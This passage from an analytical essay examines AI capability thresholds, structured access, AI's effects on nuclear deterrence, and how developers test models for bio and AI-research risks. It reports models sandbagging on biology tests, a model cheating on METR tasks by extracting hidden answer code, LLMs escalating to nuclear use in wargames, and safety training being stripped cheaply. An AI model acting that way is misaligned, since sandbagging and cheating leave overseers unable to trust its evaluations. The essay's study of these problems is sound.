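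Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for biological weapons. They point out that information about pathogens is already online and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most questions about those steps would concern ordinary biology, so a model that was certain never to help a terrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. But Karnofsky's tripwire is about this kind of practical coaching, and a developer may accept wrongly refusing some questions to make that coaching harder to get. Narayanan and Kapoor think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images because a model cannot tell which ones the subject agreed to. Defences outside the model are also worse than for phishing, since vaccines and better ventilation would help in a pandemic but take far longer to put in place than an email filter.

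They do see a use for capability tests, as early warning of what attackers can do with the best models. A company can accept that harm depends on context and still use a capability threshold to decide when it needs new defences.

### Giving people different access to the same model

A company can also offer the same model on different terms to different people, as Anthropic does when it exempts trusted users from its classifiers. The company might block a stranger's question about a virus but answer it in full for a vaccine laboratory that had proved its identity. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, trace the general idea to Toby Shevlane's proposal for "structured access", in which a developer provides a model through an interface it controls, so that it can monitor use and withdraw access from people who break the rules.

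Restricting access can reduce risk even if the company is bad at judging motives. In the invented country of the biological example, with 100 would-be attackers among 100 million adults, open access to the model produced about 10 capable attackers. Suppose instead that filters work for everyone except 10,000 approved users, whom the company picks at random. The expected number of would-be attackers among them is 0.01, and the expected number who could succeed is 0.001. Real attackers would try hard to get approved, but even if they were 100 times as likely as anyone else to succeed in this, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.1, a hundredth of the number under open access.

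Access restrictions disadvantage honest people without the right credentials, such as independent researchers or scientists at little-known institutions. Someone also has to decide who counts as legitimate, and a company making that decision may favour its best customers.

Toh and Jain would extend the idea to the whole industry, with three tiers of AI system. Systems for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and be open to anyone. Systems for research and development would require more identification and monitoring as they became more capable. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use and no public release of the weights. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers.

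Toh and Jain name the tiers after purposes, but a stated purpose cannot move a system into a lower tier than its capability warrants. A company could not put a frontier model in the first tier by calling it a tutor. Toh and Jain want tests for dangerous capabilities to matter most at the boundary between the upper two tiers. Their system of access therefore needs its own capability threshold, with the usual difficulties of wording and measurement.

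### When the weights are public

All these controls depend on the company keeping the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and the company can no longer monitor users or suspend accounts. Safety training then offers little protection. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed it from a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

The weights can also leak, as happened when Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model and someone posted it on 4chan. Even without a leak, other developers may catch up. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents appeared 14 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 and 15 months after its image generator DALL·E. If those cases are any guide, restricting access to a model may delay the spread of its capabilities by only a year or so. That could still be long enough to repair vulnerable software or prepare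 other defences.

Toh and Jain propose publishing the weights of less capable systems and withholding those of frontier models. They think that for weaker models, the benefits of open weights, including independent research and less dependence on a few companies, outweigh the harm that an altered copy could do. A developer who follows this advice has to measure a model's capability before release, because it cannot take the weights back if the measurement is wrong.

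Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if the main defences are outside the model, it may not matter much whether the weights are public. Like Microsoft and Meta, they would judge a release by how much risk it adds to what already exists. In 2024, they and a larger group judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. The judgement about software flaws may no longer hold, given that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. When such a judgement goes out of date, a company can revise its safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one whose weights it has published.

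## Whether AI's effect on nuclear deterrence can be read off the capability

A nuclear-armed state can usually control who uses its own military AI. Its rivals worry about how the AI affects their ability to retaliate, so the dispute over whether a weapon's technical properties determine its effect also applies here.

James Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to saying that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence can be judged from the capability alone. He writes of AI's "inherently destabilizing characteristics", especially that it speeds up war, makes decisions that are hard to explain, and is vulnerable to cyberattack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, puts more weight on the people and states that use it. He expects states that trust their second-strike capability to avoid risky uses of AI, and states that doubt theirs to find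 those uses more tempting. He also thinks it matters whether people trust a system more or less than its performance warrants.

Johnson's position is softer than his phrase suggests, because he also says that AI is unlikely to change much by itself and that it amplifies trends that would probably have occurred anyway. He adds that a state's perception of a system matters as much as what the system can do. If he is right about perception, knowing a system's capabilities is not enough to determine its effect on deterrence.

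### Finding launchers and submarines

AI could weaken the protection that missiles on trucks and submarines get from being hard to find. Drones can watch an area for long periods, and algorithms can combine their images with other intelligence fast enough to follow a launcher in near real time. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they pass.

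Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 0.2 chance of locating each one and a 0.9 chance of destroying any it locates. On average, 100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 82 launchers survive an attack. If better sensing raises the chance of location to 0.9, only 19 survive on average, although neither side's missiles have changed.

This would be a clear loss of stability on the first-strike index. The same sensor can also lead to an arms race, because the country would need about 430 launchers to get back to 82 survivors.

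Horowitz doubts that attackers will get such good odds, because a launcher may move before its position reaches the strike forces and their weapon arrives. If half of the located launchers escape this way, the chance of destroying one falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and about 60 survive even with the better sensor.

The average of 19 surviving launchers also leaves out how much the result could vary, which is a risk to the attacker. The system might reliably find 90 launchers out of 100. Or it might find all of them nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, perhaps because the other side has learned to fool it. The attacker would then usually face 10 surviving launchers but occasionally all 100. The average is 19 in both cases, but a cautious leader would find the second system much harder to rely on, while an attacker who trusts it too much may strike anyway.

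The same sensing could help enforce a treaty. Suppose a treaty allows 100 launchers and a country secretly keeps 120. A monitor with a 0.2 chance of finding each launcher will count about 24, compared with about 20 if the country is honest, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. With a 0.9 chance, the monitor will count about 108, which is more than the treaty allows. If both governments know cheating on this scale would be detected, they have less reason to build extra missiles in case the other has a hidden reserve.

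Images of every launcher taken on the same afternoon can still be used to count launchers a week later, when they are nearly useless for a strike. States could therefore agree to exchange only old images. But a system that can track launchers live can also count them, and a rival cannot tell from the sensor whether its owner will only use it to count. Schelling had a similar worry about inspections that might make weapons easier to destroy.

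The case that submarines can be tracked is weaker. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and cannot easily send messages through water. Horowitz thinks that fielding enough sensors would require advances in much more than AI, even against British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters. Johnson reports both sides of this debate and quotes a British rear admiral, John Gower, who thought a fairly even spread of sensors might allow a workable search plan in the open ocean.

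But Johnson argues that a belief that submarines have become easier to find would create distrust even if it were false. He also expects uncrewed vessels to be used in both defensive and offensive anti-submarine warfare. A navy could use them to check that nobody was following its own missile submarines, which would make its leaders more willing to wait in a crisis.

### Early warning and the 1983 false alarm

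In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Oko did not use machine learning, but the incident shows what could go wrong if a future officer trusts the computer more than Petrov did.

A military that wanted AI to recognise missile launches would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system or feed it false signals. If commanders trusted it completely, they might remove some or all of the watch officers.

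Keeping the officers does not solve the problem, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own better judgement. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In 2003, false confidence in the system that American Patriot missile crews used to tell friend from foe contributed to deaths from friendly fire.

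AI might also make early warning safer. Software does not get tired, and if it detects a launch sooner, leaders have more time to decide whether the warning is real. This complicates Johnson's point about speed, because faster detection restores some of the decision time that faster weapons take away.

AI's effect on deterrence depends heavily on the officer. Suppose the old system gives a false alarm once every ten years and a new AI system gives one every hundred years.

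| System and officer | Share of false alarms the officer catches | Yearly chance that a false alarm gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, sceptical officer | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI system, trusting officer | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| AI system, sceptical officer | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI system, no officer | none | 1 in 100 |

The new system is ten times as reliable as the old one, but it is five times as dangerous if the officer trusts it too much and a tenth as dangerous if the officer is sceptical.

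Horowitz's theory centres on this kind of gap. He argues that people first trust a new technology more than it deserves, which is when automation bias is most harmful. After disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. His example of the middle stage is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. A military at that stage might reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. He adds that slightly too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

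The model explains why the same software could have opposite effects in two countries, or in one country ten years apart. It is less useful for prediction, because a government that has just bought a warning system may not learn which stage it is in until after an accident. Horowitz also says that his curve is notional, and some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype.

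### Advice to commanders

Staff officers could ask a large language model to summarise intelligence or suggest responses to an enemy's move. Its answer might make a nuclear threat look like a routine option, or suggest a way to back down that frightened officers had missed. Researchers have tried to find out which is more likely by having models play national leaders.

Much of this work builds on a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. Eight copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated early on, in no predictable pattern. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one without later training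 on human feedback. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They ran the game ten times under each setting. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Removing almost all randomness from its output cut the score by 48%.

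The instruction was under 50 words long, so a small change in how people use a model can greatly change what it recommends. The study gives weaker support for its claim that calls to restrict such models are premature. It covers one model, and its score does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a player could score well by giving everything away. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the new instruction, but there had been only about six in the ten original runs.

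*AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) reports much more alarming results. Payne, who is not the Keith Payne who criticised nuclear typologies, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, each side declared an intention and secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one.

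The 95% figure may overstate how often a side fired a nuclear weapon. It counts every game in which a side reached 450 points or more on the escalation ladder. Tactical use is at 450 points, but a threat of strategic strikes is at 850, so the figure could include games in which a side only made a threat. The rules also reward escalation, because the side that climbs higher on a given turn gains territory, and enough territory wins the game. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models.

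GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of games without one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, a military that had tested the model only in slow-moving crises would have underestimated how often it could cross the threshold.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of answers, and GLM most often, in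 23%. Both are Chinese models. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

This differs greatly from Payne's 95% partly because he counted games and they counted answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. His scoring rules and the pressure of a continuing crisis may explain much of the remaining difference.

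The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked the same question twice could get quite different advice.

Models also chose nuclear options more often for some countries than for others, on average in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. An earlier benchmark, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Jensen and colleagues do not call such differences bias, because some may reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

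These experiments are weak evidence of how real commanders would act. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in exercises about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random guessing would produce with three to six options per question. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. But the study used students rather than commanders, and its exercises were not about nuclear war.

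A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. That is the more relevant comparison, although the models are now old.

None of these studies measured how commanders decide after reading a model's advice. An officer who gives the model little weight among many sources of advice might ignore a reckless suggestion, while a tired officer with automation bias might follow it. The experiments cannot show which is more common.

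### Nuclear weapons with nobody on board

In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed Russian underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Now called Poseidon, it is closer to a torpedo than a submarine, and in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz notes that people still dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States decided against this for its B-21 bomber. In 2016 the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, Robin Rand, said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

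The danger of flying without a crew is that nobody on board can notice that something is wrong. A bomber's crew can question a garbled order, but software might carry it out, or might misread an unfamiliar situation in a way its designers did not foresee.

But an uncrewed platform can stay away from its base for much longer, and an enemy knows where the bases are. Suppose a country has ten bombers that each spend a tenth of their time in the air. A surprise attack on the airfields would leave it with one on average. If uncrewed bombers could spend half their time in the air, it would have five. Those extra bombers could allow a country with a small force to wait instead of having to fire first.

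Automated command systems involve a similar trade-off. According to most accounts, if the Soviet Perimeter system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. A leader who believed retaliation would follow even if he were killed would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But a false detection during a communications failure could have started a war.

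Horowitz expects states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be most interested in such systems. Autocratic rulers may also like them because there is no crew to refuse an order. The technology is hard to classify because the states that could gain the most security from uncrewed weapons are also the ones most likely to deploy them before they work properly. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel.

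### How much can be said without evidence

Horowitz thinks AI is still too new in nuclear forces for anyone to assess its effects empirically. The evidence comes from older automation, psychology, and games with no lives at stake. Oko and Perimeter did not use AI in the modern sense. Armed forces may know more from secret tests, but outsiders cannot check the results.

None of the four uses is destabilising under every reasonable assumption. A warning system that could launch missiles without human approval comes closest. In the earlier example, even the better system with no officer would start a war by mistake about once a century. To make up for that, automatic launch would have to reduce the annual chance of a deliberate attack by more than one percentage point, which is impossible if that chance is already below 1%. A government that thinks an attack is much more likely than that could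 still conclude that the system makes its country safer.

Live tracking is also hard to justify when a state's entire nuclear force is on trucks and its rival has weapons that can reach them within minutes. The danger is much smaller if the state also has submarines that nobody can find. In both cases an analyst can say a good deal about the likely effect, but needs to know what the other side owns and how far people rely on the software, so "AI for tracking" and "AI for early warning" are too broad to list as stabilising or destabilising technologies.

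## Whether tests can show which side of a threshold a model is on

A developer checking a model against a capability threshold usually can't test the dangerous act that the threshold describes, because nobody can safely or legally try it. The developer has to test something similar and argue from the results. It does have easier access to what it is assessing than an analyst studying how a launcher-tracking system will affect deterrence, who has to find out what the rival owns. The developer can question the model on its own computers as often as it likes.

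### From a score to a finding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on its members' practice, describes three common ways to argue that a model is below a threshold. The quickest is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model that the company has already judged safe to release, the company can usually end the assessment there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is an example, since it describes that model as less capable than the company's larger ones. However, if the company misjudged the older model, it will misjudge the newer one too.

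A bottleneck assessment concentrates on a step where experts think most attackers would get stuck, such as hands-on laboratory work. If the model can't get people past that step, its other abilities matter much less. This reasoning fails if the experts chose the wrong step, or if an attacker combines two models that are good at different things.

In a threat simulation, as in Karnofsky's "limit eval", novices attempt a harmless version of a large part of the task, some with the model and some without. This is the most realistic method and by far the most expensive. It is still not fully realistic, because the organisers have to provide a laboratory and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone.

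All three methods depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Developers often test a version with little or no safety training, because refusals look the same as inability in a score and a determined user might get around them. They also give the model tools, better prompts and more time. In an Anthropic test of RNA sequence design, Claude Mythos 5's results improved on nearly every measure when the company gave it eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts and 24 hours instead of two.

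The right amount of effort depends on the attacker, since a state might build elaborate software around a model but a novice will not. Techniques also keep improving after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for these improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic noticed that the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. The company does not think this changed its conclusions.

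The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, because one test will rarely show which side of a threshold a model is on. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. In practice, experts judge the evidence as a whole.

### What a run of failures can rule out

One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something. Concluding that a model is below a threshold, which is called a rule-out, takes much more evidence.

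Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. For a true rate of 26%, this is about 5%. A tester who wants 95% confidence can therefore conclude only that the true rate is below about 26%. For *n* failures in *n* attempts, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
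|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A 10% success rate can still be a concern if it is easy to try again. At that rate, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty attempts at a software exploit might take an afternoon, while each attempt at a laboratory procedure could take weeks.

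The limits in the table also apply only to the conditions of the test. If a better prompt would triple the model's success rate, the model could fail 30 times in a row with the ordinary prompt and still have a success rate of nearly 30% with the better one. More attempts with the ordinary prompt would not show how much the better prompt helps.

A developer can run an automated quiz 300 times far more easily than it can put 300 novices in a laboratory, so precise statistics are easiest to get from the tests that least resemble the threat. Uplift is also harder to rule out than success, because the tester has to estimate two uncertain success rates, one with the model and one without.

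### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

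The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core steps were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and then produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The staff set the goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them, and participants had to pick the right chemicals from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

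Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant.

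The main result does not rule out uplift from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so this result alone is consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

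Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. But it fits their finding that, when they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

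Whether these results rule anything out depends on what "significantly help" means, and no developer had defined it with a number. The estimate would probably put the mid-2025 models below a threshold of three times the success rate on a typical laboratory task, but it would not settle whether they were below a threshold of one and a half times. Both sides of the argument can therefore cite the trial.

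The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those given models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

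### What the trial says about later models

The participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks of the trial, and the other models were older. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

The estimated uplift is the part most likely to be out of date. In the DNA task, for example, models often suggested the wrong sequences and chemicals, a weakness that developers could reduce. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best American job candidates in Anthropic's RNA design test, which is a different task but draws on some of the same skills.

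The gap between written tests and laboratory work may last longer. The mid-2025 models already outscored experts on several biology benchmarks, yet people who used them in the laboratory trial were no more likely to finish the core sequence. So a higher benchmark score in 2026 isn't enough to show that the gap has closed. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models, and Hong and colleagues took about six months to publish after their last session.

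Anthropic has run newer tests with people than Hong and colleagues' trial, but they are much smaller. Participants only write plans, so the tests cannot show whether anyone could carry out those plans. For Mythos 5, seven chemists with PhDs used the model to plan an attack with a novel chemical, while three others had only the internet. In a biological version, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in all five plans.

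### How Anthropic classified its 2026 models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 shows how a company decides when its automated tests have stopped being useful. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so it can no longer be used to distinguish them. A test can also stop being useful when scores are well below the maximum, once every new model passes the level that was supposed to cause concern.

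This has happened to some of the tests for CB-1, the threshold for significant help with known weapons. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two longer virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, it scored 0.77 and 0.91. Two earlier models had scored slightly higher on the first task. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewards, and does not think the model is less capable. That is plausible, but it means a score below 0.80 was no longer evidence of safety.

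Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1, and treated the model as if it had. Anthropic's experts thought the model could save even specialists a lot of time. The company had also been unable to rule out CB-1 for earlier, weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to classify this one as safer.

CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was a much closer call. The test is whether a model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. The best evidence that Mythos 5 could do so came from an exercise with six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have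 taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six teams are too few to prove much. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not show how much better the specialists would have done than the generalists without it.

The evidence that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 came mostly from experts who had worked with it. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, tended to produce overcomplicated designs and sometimes carried out plans after it had identified flaws in them. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory. It concluded that the model was below CB-2 but close to it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models.

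The threshold's wording mattered a great deal here. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That would seem to cross a threshold for helping such teams, but CB-2 requires the model to replace a specialist. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page on the company-policy tracker ConductAtlas, an earlier version of CB-2 focused on helping expert-backed teams. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification.

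Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The experts who tested the model for dangerous uses also disagreed widely. On a scale of 0 to 4, two chemists gave its help a 3, meaning it was equal to a knowledgeable specialist's, while another gave it a 0. Anthropic again found that the model was below CB-2, for much the same reasons, including weak ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

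These judgements are reasonable, but an outsider would struggle to repeat them. After an earlier release, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with Anthropic's decision on that model. But he thought its process for making such decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model.

### Measuring the ability to do AI research

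Anthropic's finding on AI research depended even less on standard tests. The company placed Mythos 5 below the threshold for two reasons. Its staff had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. It gave the same reasons for Mythos 5.1.

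Judging the pace requires guessing how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic measures how far a new model rises above the earlier trend on an index of its models' overall capability. Mythos 5 was above the trend by about as much as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had been. The company reads this as evidence against compounding acceleration, which should have widened the gap. But the comparison covers only two models, and an index of finished models can show a change in the pace of research only after it has happened.

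Outside evaluators have had trouble too. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

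The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

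No scoring method solves the problem. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the six attempts where it cheated gives 50%, but a result from only four tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The tester wants to know whether the model could have solved those six tasks honestly, which can't be worked out from any of these scores because the model didn't try to.

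METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model is also below the lower High level, which METR's conclusion does not confirm.

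METR also had access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR asks readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

The cheating was easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If a later model seems to cheat less, testers will have to work out whether it has become more honest or better at hiding its cheating.

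### The choice of baseline

Even if a test perfectly measured what people can do with a model, evaluators would still have to choose what to compare the result with. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that most frameworks compare new models with existing AI systems instead of with people working without AI, a point they credit to Alaga and Chen. Their paper is about cyber thresholds, but the reasoning also applies to biology. Comparing new models with existing ones can lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, in which a company gradually accepts a level of risk it would have rejected at the start.

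Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure without AI, and successive models raise this to 8%, 13% and 21%. A company has decided to act when a model at least doubles the success rate. If the company compares each model with the one before it, and the first with no AI, no model triggers action because each raises the rate by a factor of only about 1.6. The second model does trigger action if the baseline is always novices working without AI, since it raises their rate by a factor of 2.6.

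Hong and colleagues compared their novices with people who had no AI, which avoids this drift. The researchers had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Such comparisons will become harder as more websites and laboratory software include AI.

A fixed baseline year, such as the 2021 baseline OpenAI uses, has the same advantage, but the Frontier Model Forum thinks it may be too inflexible in the long run. If every novice can already get the same help from a free model, withholding a new model will do little good.

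Both comparisons are useful, but for different decisions. Comparing a model with a fixed baseline shows how much danger AI has added overall, which matters to a government deciding whether to pay for vaccines or better screening of DNA orders. Comparing it with existing models shows how much difference one company's restraint would make, but can't support a claim that the overall danger is acceptable.

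Anthropic's statements on Mythos 5 compare it both with work done without AI and with other models. For the rice exercise, the baseline was an estimate of the time needed without AI. Anthropic said the risk of a state stealing the model was no higher than for other models already on the market. It also called the overall risk from novel weapons low, though higher than for any of its previous models. A company could truthfully say that about several models in a row while the risk kept rising.

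Jackson and colleagues also object to yes-or-no thresholds. They would estimate the probability of harm by combining test results, data on real attacks and expert opinion in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. A probability would describe a borderline model like Mythos 5 better than "not crossed" does. But where data is scarce, most of the probabilities in the network would come from the kind of expert judgement companies already use.

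### Acting without an exact answer

When a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can assume that it has and add the safeguards. This is a good answer to much of the problem, because safeguards that are easy to add can be worth having well before anyone is sure that a model is dangerous. Anthropic takes this approach with CB-1, and says the exact finding matters less to its assessment of risk once the protections are in place. OpenAI likewise treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity.

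The burden falls largely on people with legitimate questions. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, it added safeguards, including new filters for advanced biology. In the company's apps, a question that sets off a filter goes to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

Precaution can also make the threshold less informative. If a company assumes that every new model has crossed CB-1, the label no longer distinguishes a model that might slightly help a novice from one that could guide the novice through the whole process. The company then has less reason to pay for a large laboratory trial, since the result is unlikely to change its safeguards. But governments and other developers might need that result to decide how urgently to prepare.

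The approach works best when adequate safeguards already exist, which is less true of CB-2. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 without finding that the model had crossed that threshold, but filters do nothing against someone who steals the weights. The company says a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of stealing them. It does not think states are prioritising such attempts, and it is still developing its defences against them.

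## Whether attack and defence can be told apart: the cyber evidence

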